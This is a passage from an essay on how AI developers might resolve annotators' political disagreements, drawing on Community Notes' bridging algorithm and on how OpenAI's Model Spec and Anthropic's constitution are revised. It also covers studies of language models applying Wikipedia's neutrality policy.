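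A less ambitious option is to collect annotators' objections and let the developer decide. Park (2024) tested DynamicLabels, a tool that gives developers feedback and suggested labels from online workers. In a study with 16 participants, the feedback helped them find weaknesses and unusual cases they might have missed. But the developer can still ignore an objection. Annotators would have more influence if they could challenge a guideline anonymously, on paid time, and receive a written answer that other annotators could read.

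### Conformity and confident speakers

Discussion can also produce agreement for bad reasons. A Wikibench participant worried that if the "big guys" labelled edits one way, "the small guys will follow". This is possible because an edit's page shows everyone's username and label, so editors who label an edit from that page can see what others chose before they decide. Matching labels may therefore be weaker evidence than they seem.

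Schaekermann and colleagues took precautions against conformity. Workers labelled each case alone first, used random pseudonyms in the discussion, and submitted their final labels before seeing anyone else's. They could also choose "irresolvable". In groups that began split two to one, the original majority's answer became the final result about half the time.

The researchers conclude that their method discourages groupthink, but this test can't establish that, because "not the majority's answer" includes groups that failed to agree as well as groups that the dissenter persuaded. Some dissenters may also have changed their labels to fit in. A better test would start some groups with a wrong majority and others with a right one. If people responded only to good arguments, wrong majorities should lose much more often than right ones.

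Surprisingly, groups were more likely to agree when one member dominated the discussion, writing much more than another, and when they agreed, they were also more likely to be right. The member who wrote the most may often have been the one who understood the rules. This is less reassuring for political labels, where the person who writes the most may instead be the one who cares most about the outcome.

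Persuasive writing has a similar risk, because it can change more answers without making the changes more likely to be correct. Workers changed 46 percent of their answers after reading better-written arguments by Drapeau and colleagues, compared with 20 percent after reading arguments by other workers. About the same share of changes led to the correct answer in both cases.

The mix of annotators affects who has to argue alone. Suppose 80 percent of annotators lean towards one party and 20 percent towards the other. In randomly chosen groups of three, about 51 percent will have nobody from the smaller side, and another 38 percent will have one person from that side and two from the other. A developer could instead pair one annotator from each side, as *Cicero* paired workers with opposite answers. Schaekermann and colleagues found that groups split one against one were more likely to reach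 agreement than those split two against one.

### What would it cost to discuss only contested labels?

Developers could collect independent labels first and discuss only the items on which annotators disagree. Wikipedia's older labels can be used to estimate how many items that might be. Of 4,262 edits, volunteers had marked 365 as unsure, and their labels on another 660 conflicted with whether editors had reverted the edit, for a total of 24 percent. This estimate is rough, partly because reverts are themselves poor labels, and the share for political questions could be higher.

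If annotators discussed 24 percent of the 40,000 pairs of answers in NVIDIA's dataset, they would hold 9,600 discussions. At the rate in *Cicero*, a discussion between two workers would cost $1. That is probably too low, because comparing two long answers takes more time than judging a sentence. A more cautious estimate is $15 per discussion, with three annotators spending 15 minutes each at $20 an hour.

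| Pairs discussed | Number | Cost at $1 each | Cost at $15 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 40,000 | $40,000 | $600,000 |
| Contested pairs only | 9,600 | $9,600 | $144,000 |

These figures leave out the original labels, recruitment and time spent waiting for partners. With a million pairs, discussing the contested 24 percent at $15 each would cost $3.6 million. If 5 percent of the million pairs were political and the developer had annotators discuss only the contested 24 percent of those, the cost would fall to $180,000. A large AI company could easily afford that, but it might have more trouble finding people to do 9,000 hours of careful work.

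The main weakness of this plan is that it misses items that all the annotators agree on but get wrong. If all the annotators of a voter identification question share a political view, they may never disagree, so they would have nothing to discuss. The developer should also send a random sample of uncontested items to annotators with opposing views. In the 40,000-pair example, sampling 5 percent of the uncontested items would add 1,520 discussions and about $23,000 at the higher rate.

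Annotators may also change their labels to avoid a discussion, or to get one if it pays well. To prevent the first problem, Schaekermann and colleagues gave ordinary labelling tasks to workers who had few disagreements to discuss, so agreeing with others didn't save them any work. A developer could do the same and pay equally for both kinds of task.

Annotators aren't good at predicting which items will cause disagreement, although doing so before collecting several labels for each item would be cheaper. On the sentences about where people had lived, their predictions scored 61 percent on a measure where guessing scores 50. On sarcasm, they did no better than chance.

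The $15 for a discussion could instead buy several ordinary labels on new examples. Those labels may be more useful for training if their errors are random, but not if annotators share a slant or misunderstand the guideline in the same way. Discussion is therefore most useful for the examples used to test a finished model, where each error distorts the result, and for a first batch of perhaps 200 contested items. Discussing that batch would cost $3,000, and the developer could use the results to correct the guideline before paying for the other labels.

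## Whose judgments should count when annotators still disagree?

When annotators disagree about values, no aggregation rule is neutral, because each rule gives the two sides different amounts of influence. Majority vote works well for factual questions, but on political ones the result often depends on which side had more annotators. Bridging, which requires support from people who usually disagree, protects the smaller side better. However, in its largest trial, Community Notes on the social network X, only about one note in nine gets enough support to appear.

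### Do annotators' politics change their labels?

Community Notes provides the largest body of evidence on this question. Volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) tested how well they could predict ratings withheld from their model. A model that used only the rater's usual generosity and the note's general popularity had a typical error of 0.377. Adding one number for each rater's viewpoint and one for each note's reduced the typical error to 0.309 and cut the squared error by about a third.

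The model infers these viewpoints from the ratings, not from a survey. But *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) compared X's viewpoint scores with outside measures of ideology in 13 countries and found that the scores align with the left-right divide. Paid annotators might divide less sharply than these volunteers, who choose which notes to rate.

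Developers often can't check whether annotators' politics affected their labels, because they don't record those politics. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) used six annotators to label anti-immigrant comments on TikTok. The researchers hadn't screened them for political orientation, and list this as a limitation because orientation may affect how people interpret such comments.

*Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found a link between annotators' ethnicity and polarized labels for toxicity or hate speech in all but one of the datasets it tested. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders rated content about Asians as less toxic than Asian annotators did, but they rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did.

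Most datasets have too few annotators per example to compare groups reliably. The main exception is DICES, a 2023 collection of chatbot conversations rated for safety. In one part, more than 100 people rated each of 350 conversations. DICES records the raters' gender, age and ethnicity, but not their political party. PRISM, from 2024, collected feedback on 21 language models from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Participants mostly rated their own conversations, so PRISM is better for studying what different people want from a chatbot than for comparing how they label the same answer.

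### Error, ambiguity or values?

Annotators can disagree because of an error, an ambiguous guideline or different values, and each cause calls for a different response. An annotator who misreads a turnout figure has made an error. A guideline is ambiguous if, for example, it doesn't define "neutral". Annotators disagree about values when they accept the same facts and the same definition but differ on whether an answer about voter identification should start with the risk of fraud or the risk of turning away eligible voters.

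Majority vote is a good way to correct annotators' errors. If nine annotators each have a 70 percent chance of being right, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be right about 90 percent of the time. The calculation fails if annotators share a misconception, and it is meaningless if there is no right answer. If annotators disagree because a guideline is ambiguous, the developer needs to write a clearer one. Disagreements about values remain after the developer has corrected the errors and clarified the guideline.

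A split along party lines can be about facts as well as values. In 2026 a false rumour spread on X that Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. Volunteers wrote fifty notes to correct it. According to *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, none of the notes appeared, because raters couldn't agree on facts that anyone could verify.

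Developers can partly separate the causes of disagreement by asking the same annotators again a few weeks later. Careless errors will often change, while value judgments should mostly stay the same. False beliefs will stay the same too, so developers need to check the facts against a source before treating a disagreement as legitimate.

### Nine annotators and four rules

Suppose a developer asks six Democrats and three Republicans whether each of three answers about the voter identification law is fair. As before, answer A gives supporters and opponents equal space, and answer B summarises the research on fraud and turnout. Answer C is a revision of B without the hint that the law changed turnout, and with each opinion attributed to the people who hold it. The developer could combine the nine labels for each answer in four ways.

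- Majority vote gives each answer the label that most annotators chose.
- A distribution keeps the proportions, so the model learns that 67 percent of annotators called an answer fair.
- A chosen jury gives each group a set number of seats, whatever its share of the workforce. Here each party gets three.
- Bridging accepts an answer only if people who usually disagree both support it.

With invented votes, the results would be as follows.

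| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats who call it fair | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Republicans who call it fair | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Majority vote | Fair, 5–4 | Fair, 6–3 | Fair, 8–1 |
| Distribution | 56% fair | 67% fair | 89% fair |
| Jury | Fair, 4–2 on average | Tied, 3–3 | Fair, at least 5–1 |
| Bridging | Not accepted | Not accepted | Accepted |

All four rules select C. If the developer had only A and B, the majority would choose B, the jury would choose A, and neither option would pass the bridging rule.

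A distribution keeps the most information, but the disagreement can still disappear later in training. If the developer trains a reward model on these proportions, the chatbot will learn to prefer B to A, just as it would under majority vote. The proportions are also rough with only nine annotators. If people in general were evenly divided over an answer, six or more of the nine would call it fair about a quarter of the time.

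The jury method comes from Gordon and colleagues (2022), who trained a model to predict how individual annotators would label a new example. A developer can choose the makeup of a jury and see its predicted verdict without recruiting jurors each time. Munir and colleagues report that changing the jury's makeup altered 14 percent of toxicity classifications. Because the jurors' votes are predictions, they can't take account of a new argument or source as a person's vote can.

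### Why a mixed workforce isn't enough

Suppose the developer had hired eight Democrats and one Republican, noticed the imbalance, and replaced two of the Democrats with Republicans. Answer B would now pass by 6–3 instead of 8–1, but majority vote would give it the same label. The same would happen with every answer that Democrats like and Republicans don't. Recruiting more Republicans wouldn't change these labels until they had five of the nine places, and then the Democrats would lose every one of these votes.

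The smaller group can influence the result when the larger one is divided. In the example, answer A passes because of Republican votes. But on questions that divide annotators strictly by party, majority vote in a mixed workforce produces the same labels as a workforce drawn only from the larger party. An outnumbered editor on a mixed Wikipedia team can at least add a sourced paragraph.

### How Community Notes identifies agreement between opponents

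Community Notes predicts the rating that a person *u* will give a note *n* with this formula:

predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

The first term, μ, is the overall average. The rater term, *i*ᵤ, is higher for people who call most notes helpful. The note term, *i*ₙ, measures how helpful a note seems regardless of the rater's viewpoint. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint score by the note's, which raises the predicted rating when the two scores have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs.

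The algorithm starts with small random viewpoint scores and repeatedly adjusts all the terms until its predictions fit the ratings. People who rate the same notes in the same way end up with similar scores, without anyone labelling them as left or right. The method also penalises large values, which keeps the values for people and notes with few ratings close to zero.

X decides whether to show a note mainly by its note term. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the thresholds for the core version of the system. A note with a term of at least 0.40 counts as helpful and appears under the post, and one at −0.08 or below counts as not helpful. Notes in between need more ratings. Among other checks, X excludes notes with a viewpoint score of 0.5 or more on either side.

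A simplified calculation with the nine annotators shows why this differs from counting votes. If every Democrat has a viewpoint of −1, every Republican has +1, the rater terms are zero and μ is 0.4, the note term is the rating that a person exactly in the middle would give, minus 0.4. For answer B, Democrats average 1 and Republicans average 0, so a person in the middle would give 0.5 and the note term is 0.1, well below the threshold. The note term is 0.27 for answer A and 0.52 for answer C, so only C passes.

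If 60 Democrats instead of six had approved of B, its overall approval would have risen to 95 percent, but its note term would still be 0.1. The extra support would come from people whose approval the model already predicts, so it is no evidence that opponents would approve.

A developer couldn't run the real system on these nine people and three answers. Viewpoint scores depend on a history of ratings, and Meta's *Community Notes*, a similar feature on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, counts a contributor's ratings only after they have submitted ten. The system must also estimate the midpoint between the two sides. If most annotators come from one side, the penalty on large scores could pull the midpoint towards them, so bridging reduces the need for a balanced workforce but doesn't remove it.

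### Most notes never appear

The Community Notes that researchers have checked are usually accurate. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that found 97 percent of the notes it examined on Covid-19 and vaccines entirely accurate, and another in which reposts fell by 46 percent after a note appeared. Miller and colleagues run Community Notes, so they have an interest in its reputation, but outside researchers did both studies. The accuracy figure covers only one subject and doesn't measure how many false posts had no note.

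Andreou and Sirivianos found that X had shown 10.85 percent of 2.3 million notes with at least five ratings. They used keywords to sort about a fifth of the notes into topics, and the share shown varied widely by topic.

| Topic | Share of notes shown |
|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% |
| AI and technology | 21.7% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% |
| Covid and vaccines | 9.0% |
| Elections | 7.4% |
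| Immigration | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% |

A hidden note isn't necessarily a loss, because it may be wrong or unnecessary, or a better note may already be on the post. Notes also commonly stay hidden because too few people rate them. A note needs about ten ratings before it can appear, and Miller and colleagues report that 54 percent of undecided notes have fewer. This shortage matters less to AI developers, who can pay people to rate every item.

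Disagreement is harder to fix. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti argue that the system moderates polarizing posts too little by design, since opponents are least likely to support the same note on these posts. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that before the November midterm elections, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found no note on 93.1 percent of the false election claims it examined on X, including some about voter identification laws. Bridging therefore protects users from one-sided corrections but often leaves false claims uncorrected.

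Notes can also arrive late. A public comment (2025) to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, analysed notes on X and found that they appeared too slowly. According to the comment, criticism of the delays led X to test a new scoring method in November 2025. Part of the delay comes before anyone writes a note. X gives AI note writers lists of posts on which users seem to want a note. The median post was about ten hours old when it reached the most selective list, and three hours old when it reached the broadest.

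### AI now writes about half the published notes

X and outside developers have been able to run AI note writers since September 2025. X's Community Writer wrote 41 percent of all notes proposed in June 2026 and 52 percent of those published. For 42 percent of posts with a published note, no human had proposed one. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, points out that X runs all six of the AI writers that dominate the system.

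Human raters still decide which notes appear, and AI-written notes must meet the same threshold as notes written by people. More notes are reaching the public as a result. Miller and colleagues report that the number published each day rose by 86 percent in about a year.

However, the company has more influence over what raters see. It trained one of its writing models on what people had found helpful, and another program picks the posts where a note is most likely to succeed. A third can delete a note after as few as three ratings if it predicts the note will fail. This saves volunteers' time, but it may also steer the system toward subjects where notes succeed more easily, such as cryptocurrency scams, and away from disputed elections. Miller and colleagues find that human writers often do best on subjects that change quickly or require nuance.

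A chatbot trained on bridged labels could similarly learn to satisfy both parties by leaving out an accurate figure on voter fraud that one of them dislikes. Developers would need to check separately for missing facts, since two sides can agree on an incomplete answer.

### Does consensus hide legitimate disagreement?

Munir and colleagues make the broadest case against forcing annotators into a consensus. They argue that majority vote silences minorities on subjective questions such as toxicity, and usually favours the perspective of white Western men. The usual measures of data quality make this worse because they reward agreement. A model can then score well on tests that reflect the same majority view while serving everyone else badly. They hold that the correct label on such questions is a distribution of people's experiences, not an average.

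Bridging systems like Community Notes may also push minority raters towards the majority's view, according to a 2026 argument that Andreou and Sirivianos cite. Its proponents would give more weight to raters who have proved reliable, even if they often disagree. AI developers who screen annotators for agreement could screen for consistency instead, which would keep the careful dissenters.

The argument is strongest for judgments that depend on experience, such as whether a remark is insulting. It is weaker for claims that people can check, like the Los Angeles vote count, where preserving the disagreement would preserve a mistake. One of the review's examples also counts against the argument. In conflict zones, people disagreed about up to 71 percent of possible hate speech. Much of that disagreement evidently came from missing knowledge, since Munir and colleagues say that discussion among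 local experts could resolve it by supplying context.

The main reply is that, in practice, somebody still has to combine the labels when annotators disagree. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) make this point in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, where they analyse AI development through social choice theory, the study of how groups turn conflicting preferences into a decision. A chatbot gives each user one answer at a time, and a content filter must either remove a post or leave it up. A developer who refuses to choose a rule for combining labels will end up with one anyway, through some default in the training software.

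Developers need a decision, but they can keep every annotator's label and reasons alongside it, much as Wikibench keeps individual labels beside a shared one. They could then apply a different decision rule later, or find out which group's labels are repeatedly overruled.

Unlike a content filter, a chatbot can also describe the disagreement in a single answer, as a Wikipedia article would. Bridging is useful for choosing among such answers. If neither answer A nor answer B passes, someone can write answer C and ask the annotators again.

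### Which groups get a say, and who chooses them?

The jury and the simplified bridging calculation both give Democrats and Republicans equal weight as groups, although the workforce has twice as many Democrats, so each Republican counts as much as two Democrats. This violates anonymity, a standard principle of social choice theory under which a decision shouldn't depend on who cast which vote. A developer can defend the exception by saying that the workforce reflects who happened to be hired and doesn't represent the public, but then has to say what the right weights are.

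In the example, the choice between A and B depends entirely on these weights, so whoever sets them can decide the result without reading either answer. All the Democrats and none of the Republicans call B fair, so B's support equals the Democrats' weight. A third of the Democrats and all the Republicans call A fair. B therefore wins if Democrats have more than 60 percent of the weight, and A wins if they have less.

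People also divide along lines other than party. When Andreou and Sirivianos added a second viewpoint score to their model, its predictions improved again. They interpret this second dimension as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news organisations. TheyLooked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided raters politically. X had shown 71.5 percent of those that also caused little division on the second dimension, but only 11.7 percent of those that caused the most. Some of these divisive notes may have been less helpful. Still, a developer who balanced Democrats and Republicans could easily, without noticing, recruit only people who trust election officials.

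Other groups have a claim because the subject affects them directly. For a voter identification law, they might include citizens without ID and the officials who run polling places. Their experience could help them catch errors that other annotators miss, but it doesn't obviously entitle them to more say over which political values should come first in an answer. Bachmann and colleagues add that people who never label anything, including the general public, have a stake in who the annotators are and how the developer combines their labels.

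The most active people can also gain unintended influence. On Community Notes, the most active 1 percent of raters cast 23.1 percent of all ratings. A developer can prevent this by limiting how many labels each person contributes or giving every person the same total weight.

Bachmann and colleagues think the weights may need to differ between stages of development, and that the public should set them democratically, perhaps through a council with expert advisers. That would take the decision away from the developer, but somebody would still have to choose the council's members and the questions it considers. Developers could make the weights easier to challenge by publishing them with a list of the labels that would change under other reasonable weights. The list would show critics which labels to examine first, and if it were very short, the dispute over representation would matter little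 for that dataset.

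## Could the rules for a model's behaviour be written and amended as Wikipedia's are?

Developers could open parts of a model specification to public amendment, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has done so. Both companies publish their rules and invite comments but keep the final decision. Opening the text might achieve little by itself, because a neutrality rule affects a model only through the examples and tests the developer uses to train it.

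### How OpenAI revises its Model Spec

OpenAI released the first Model Spec in 2024 and has revised it often. Its *Model Release Notes* list updates in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026, and a larger revision followed on 29 October 2026. OpenAI wrote in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand human values to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation. Constantin reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) that the Spec now centres on five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

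OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes how the company revises the Spec. Any employee can comment on it or propose a change. Staff from research, product, safety, legal and other departments give their views, and a broad group of them approves the final text. Changes often start with a confusing passage, a failure in testing, a new product or a public complaint. OpenAI reports that people could often reach real consensus once they had written down the trade-offs precisely. But these people work for the same company, so political opponents might not agree as easily.

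Some of the rules are fixed, mostly those against serious harm. The rest are defaults that users and developers can change. Objectivity is a default that only an explicit instruction can override. A user can ask for a one-sided essay on voter identification laws, but the model shouldn't start to favour the user's side just because a question sounds partisan. OpenAI has promised never to use hidden instructions in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity on purpose.

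The Spec is mainly for human readers, and staff use it to design training and tests. In one technique, deliberative alignment, they train a model to reason about the written rules before it answers. Staff try to keep the Spec no more than about three months ahead of what the models do. When OpenAI described the process in March, it also released a set of test scenarios that cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

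The guidance on politics has changed. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* lists "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the defaults in the first version. Under the detailed text, which resembled Wikipedia's rule, the model was to describe significant viewpoints, particularly those with support from reliable sources, and make clear which were minority positions. Constantin reports that under the October 2026 version, the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively.

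On voter identification, the 2024 wording gives a model some reason to prefer answer B, the summary of research. But the word "objectively" alone doesn't decide between B and answer A, which gives each side equal space. OpenAI has a good standard for a well-written rule, which is that one reader should be able to use it to write an answer that another reader recognises as clearly following or breaking it. The company could show A and B to people who had read only the rule. If they disagreed about which answer complied, the rule would need more work.

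Worked examples could fill such gaps. But Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who compared the old and new versions of OpenAI's Model Spec line by line, found that many of the new examples have obvious answers. His main new criticism in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is that they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in hard cases.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published its current style of constitution on 21 January 2026. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) list several Claude models among the authors, thank external reviewers, and describe the document as crucial to training. Anthropic also says that Claude uses the constitution to produce training data, including example conversations and rankings of possible answers.

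On contested political questions, Claude should by default give balanced information, use neutral terms and not volunteer its own opinions, and it may politely decline to share them if asked. It should be able to make the strongest case for a position in terms its supporters would accept. This resembles Wikipedia's original test of neutrality, that both sides should find the wording acceptable. However, Claude should also state clear evidence plainly, even if some people dislike it.

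These instructions suit answer C, the corrected version of B with attributed opinions. They help less when one side would see a plain statement of the evidence as unfair. If supporters of the law reject an accurate summary of the research on fraud, the model has to decide whether the evidence is clear enough to ignore their objection.

Yuval Shany, a legal scholar at Oxford, thinks Claude's constitution makes a meaningful contribution to transparency, though one that could have been more meaningful. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany credits it with concrete definitions, examples and priorities, and with openness about awkward subjects such as the weight it gives to Anthropic's own interests.

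### Comparison with a Wikipedia policy page

| | Wikipedia policy page | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may propose a change? | Almost anyone | Any employee; outsiders can send comments | Staff and invited reviewers; Claude models also gave input |
| Who decides? | Editors, by consensus | A group of employees from several departments | Anthropic |
| Are reasons and past cases public? | Yes, in discussion archives and the page's history | Old versions, notes on changes and selected examples are public, but internal debates aren't | The text explains many of its rules, but the drafting debates aren't public |
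| Can anyone appeal? | Yes, by reopening the discussion or asking the wider community | No formal procedure | No formal procedure |

Wikipedia is less open in practice than the table suggests, because experienced editors quickly undo policy changes that lack agreement. But a newcomer can at least read the earlier arguments and answer them in public.

OpenAI comes closer to Wikipedia's approach than most companies. It has put its Model Spec in the public domain and publishes new versions on the software site GitHub, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. Anyone can therefore copy and rewrite the rules, though doing so won't change ChatGPT. In the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI also promised users transparency about the important rules and reasons behind its models' behaviour.

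In the October 2026 version of the Spec, OpenAI moved a rule about limiting the side effects of a model's actions from the highest level of authority to one that users can override. Mowshowitz found the change in the published notes and regretted it, although an AI model's answer to Mowshowitz was that it would make no practical difference. A Wikipedia editor who regretted a policy change could read the discussion behind it, ask for a reversal and expect other editors to respond. Readers of the Spec can send a comment, but OpenAI doesn't have to answer it.

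The public has no formal role in the chain of authority either. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work. Users can therefore ask for a different answer about voter identification, but they have no formal say in the default answer that everyone else gets.

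### What happened when developers asked the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot, in a project called Collective Constitutional AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote on each other's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers looked for statements that both main opinion groups supported, a form of bridging, and edited them into a public constitution.

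About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with those in the one Anthropic's staff had written. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality. Anthropic then trained a model on each constitution. The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the one trained on the public constitution showed less social bias, such as stereotyping by age or disability.

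The two models had similar political leanings, even though one constitution emphasised impartiality more. This may be because general statements in favour of impartiality don't specify what a model should do about a particular law. The selection method also tended to leave out statements that divided the groups, including one asking AI to put the needs of marginalised communities first. The participants therefore agreed on principles without settling many of the political questions that make neutrality difficult.

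Anthropic adopted little of the text directly. It added a principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3, released in March 2024.

For OpenAI's collective alignment project, published in August 2025, more than 1,000 people from around the world ranked possible responses to questions on which people's values differ, and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their rankings with those a model produced by applying the Spec. It found that participants mostly agreed with the Spec, and used the disagreements to look for possible changes to it.

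This method is better for finding an ambiguous rule. People who all support "objectivity" may disagree when they have to choose between answers A and B. But a mismatch may arise because the participants reject the rule, the model misread it, or none of the available answers was good.

OpenAI says the September 2025 version of the Spec included several improvements based on this input. They affected the sections on safety limits and on seeking the truth, the second of which includes the rules on objectivity. Constantin reports that after the October 2026 revision, the company again asked people where they disagreed with the balance it had struck.

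Both projects were consultations, since the companies chose the questions and decided what to adopt. Bachmann and colleagues mention the Democracy Levels Framework, which ranks public involvement in AI from minimal consultation to substantive collective control. A developer would move up this scale if it agreed in advance to adopt certain results, or to explain publicly why it rejected them. Most people don't know how training works, so Bachmann and colleagues suggest giving participants time to deliberate, or letting expert civil society organisations represent them.

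### Recording hard cases as precedents

OpenAI compares its task to a legal system's, where a constitution can't anticipate every case and courts fill the gaps with rulings. The Spec contains a small number of examples, usually with one answer that follows a rule and one that breaks it. OpenAI's staff choose examples that make the intended decision clear, so they are more like textbook illustrations than a record of past disputes.

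*Case Repositories*, a 2023 proposal by Feng and colleagues, describes how to build a larger collection of cases. Researchers would first gather difficult questions that people might ask an AI. Experts would then identify the details that affect the right answer, and a language model would change those details to generate new versions of each question. Members of the public would then judge and improve the cases.

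For the voter identification question, an entry could contain answers A, B and C, the ruling, the reasons for it, and any dissent. Suppose C was chosen because it presented the research in proportion and attributed each opinion. If the next dispute were about signature checks on postal votes, people could argue about whether the cases were similar enough for that ruling to apply, but they wouldn't have to debate what neutrality means from the beginning.

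Precedents can also preserve mistakes. New studies of turnout might make an old ruling wrong. People who disliked the ruling might also think the developer was using it to shut down debate, a complaint Sanger makes about old decisions on Wikipedia. Each entry would need a date, its sources and a way to reopen it. The developer should also keep some cases out of training and use them as tests. Otherwise a model could do well by memorising the rulings without learning to handle new cases.

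### Can a model apply a neutrality rule?

Even a well-written rule may not be enough. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could apply Wikipedia's neutrality rule to individual edits. They used pairs of texts from Wikipedia's records, each made up of a text that an editor had flagged as not neutral and the corrected version. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a Mistral model had to classify 300 texts as biased or neutral. Half the texts came from each category, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

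The models averaged 58 percent accuracy, and the best result was 64 percent. The researchers tried giving them a minimal instruction, the text of Wikipedia's policy, or the policy with extra guidance on wording, and also tried adding ten past decisions on the same topic. None of this made a significant difference to accuracy. The models also made opposite mistakes. Without examples, GPT-3.5 classified 83 percent of the texts as biased, while Mistral's model too often classified them as neutral.

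The models relied heavily on loaded words. One text reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite. GPT-4 mistook "hypocrite" for an opinion stated as fact and classified the text as biased. But the text attributed the word to the advertisement, as Wikipedia's rule requires.

The test treats one editor's correction as the right answer, so a model would lose a point for noticing a loaded word that the editor had missed. In another part of the study, an editor had changed "can treat" to "treats" in a statement about the conditions a herbal medicine clinic treats, which made the claim stronger. GPT-4 suggested "claims to treat". The 64 percent therefore partly measures agreement with particular editors. The study also covered only biased language, so it can't show whether a model can judge due weight.

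In the next test, GPT-4 rewrote 200 of the biased texts. It removed 79 percent of the words that editors had removed, but only 37 percent of the words it removed were also removed by editors. Not counting common words such as "the", editors removed an average of 2.4 words per text and added 1.4, while GPT-4 removed 5.8 and added 8.0. In one text, the editor had deleted only "unfortunately", while GPT-4 made many other changes.

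With the simpler of two methods, telling the model to change only what was necessary raised the share of its removals that matched an editor's from 37 to 47 percent, but lowered the share of editors' removals that it matched from 77 to 67 percent. Extra changes also make work for Wikipedia's volunteers, who have to check whether the model has altered a fact.

The researchers then showed both rewrites to 147 paid American participants without saying who had written them. Participants judged GPT-4's version more neutral about 70 percent of the time and more fluent 61 percent of the time. No Wikipedia editors rated the rewrites, so we don't know which versions experienced editors would prefer. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that better grammar and style influenced the participants. If so, developers who ask the public to identify the most neutral answer may reward polished writing.

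Bayer and Bri note in *LLMs and NPOV, 20 years of user blocks, Esperanto and Volapük Wikipedias* that the study first appeared in 2024 and used models from around 2022 and 2023. Current models may do much better, so the study's percentages shouldn't guide decisions about them. Its method is more lasting, and researchers could repeat it with new models and several editors judging each text.

### Teaching neutrality with 300 examples

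A developer can also train a model on good and bad answers instead of only giving it a rule. *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues, 2025) describes how this was done at Google with 300 examples on 89 topics that are controversial in the United States, such as the legal drinking age. Four expert writers read Wikipedia's policy, gathered sources and wrote answers of one or two paragraphs. They criticised one another's drafts until their colleagues approved them.

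The writers also deliberately wrote one-sided answers so that the model could learn from bad examples. Three to five people scored each answer from 0 to 5, and the 172 of 300 answers that averaged at least 3 counted as neutral. Drafting three neutral answers took one to two hours, so drafting 172 would have taken roughly 57 to 115 hours before any revisions, far less than labelling a dataset the size of NVIDIA's.

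Google first trained PaLM 2, an older model, to imitate the 132 best answers. It then trained a reward model on all 300 scores and used it to improve PaLM 2's answers further. The researchers adjusted only a small set of added parameters to limit overfitting, in which a model memorises the examples instead of learning a general pattern. The table gives results for questions on 30 topics that weren't in the training examples.

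| Version of PaLM 2 | Rated neutral | Gave supporting details | Oversimplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43% | 55% | 27% |
| With written instructions | 80% | 31% | 57% |
| With instructions and training on the best answers | 98% | 66% | 31% |
| With instructions and both stages of training | 99% | 86% | 9% |

Written instructions nearly doubled the share of neutral answers but made the answers less informative. The examples largely fixed this, probably because they showed the model what an informative answer looks like, which an abstract rule didn't do.

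The figures come from automatic ratings by Google's Gemini 1.5. It agreed with the human verdict on 95 percent of the 300 original examples, but this doesn't show that it is equally reliable on text written by a model. With an error rate of about 5 percent, the difference between 98 and 99 percent means little. The larger improvements in detail and oversimplification are more convincing.

None of the three measures checked whether an answer was true, and a calm summary of both sides can still mislead a reader about the law. In one of the study's sample answers, the fully trained model wrote that the US Supreme Court had ruled in 2019 that partisan gerrymandering (drawing voting districts to favour a party) is "not unconstitutional". The court actually ruled that federal courts can't decide such claims.

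Hoffmann and colleagues also changed Wikipedia's definition of neutrality. They wanted people to feel that an answer represented their views, so they allowed a widely held moral position to count as much as peer-reviewed research. They left out topics with a scientific consensus. In the voter identification example, their approach would favour answer A more than Wikipedia's rule does. The experiment shows that a few hundred careful examples can teach a model one kind of neutrality, but the developer still has to choose which kind.

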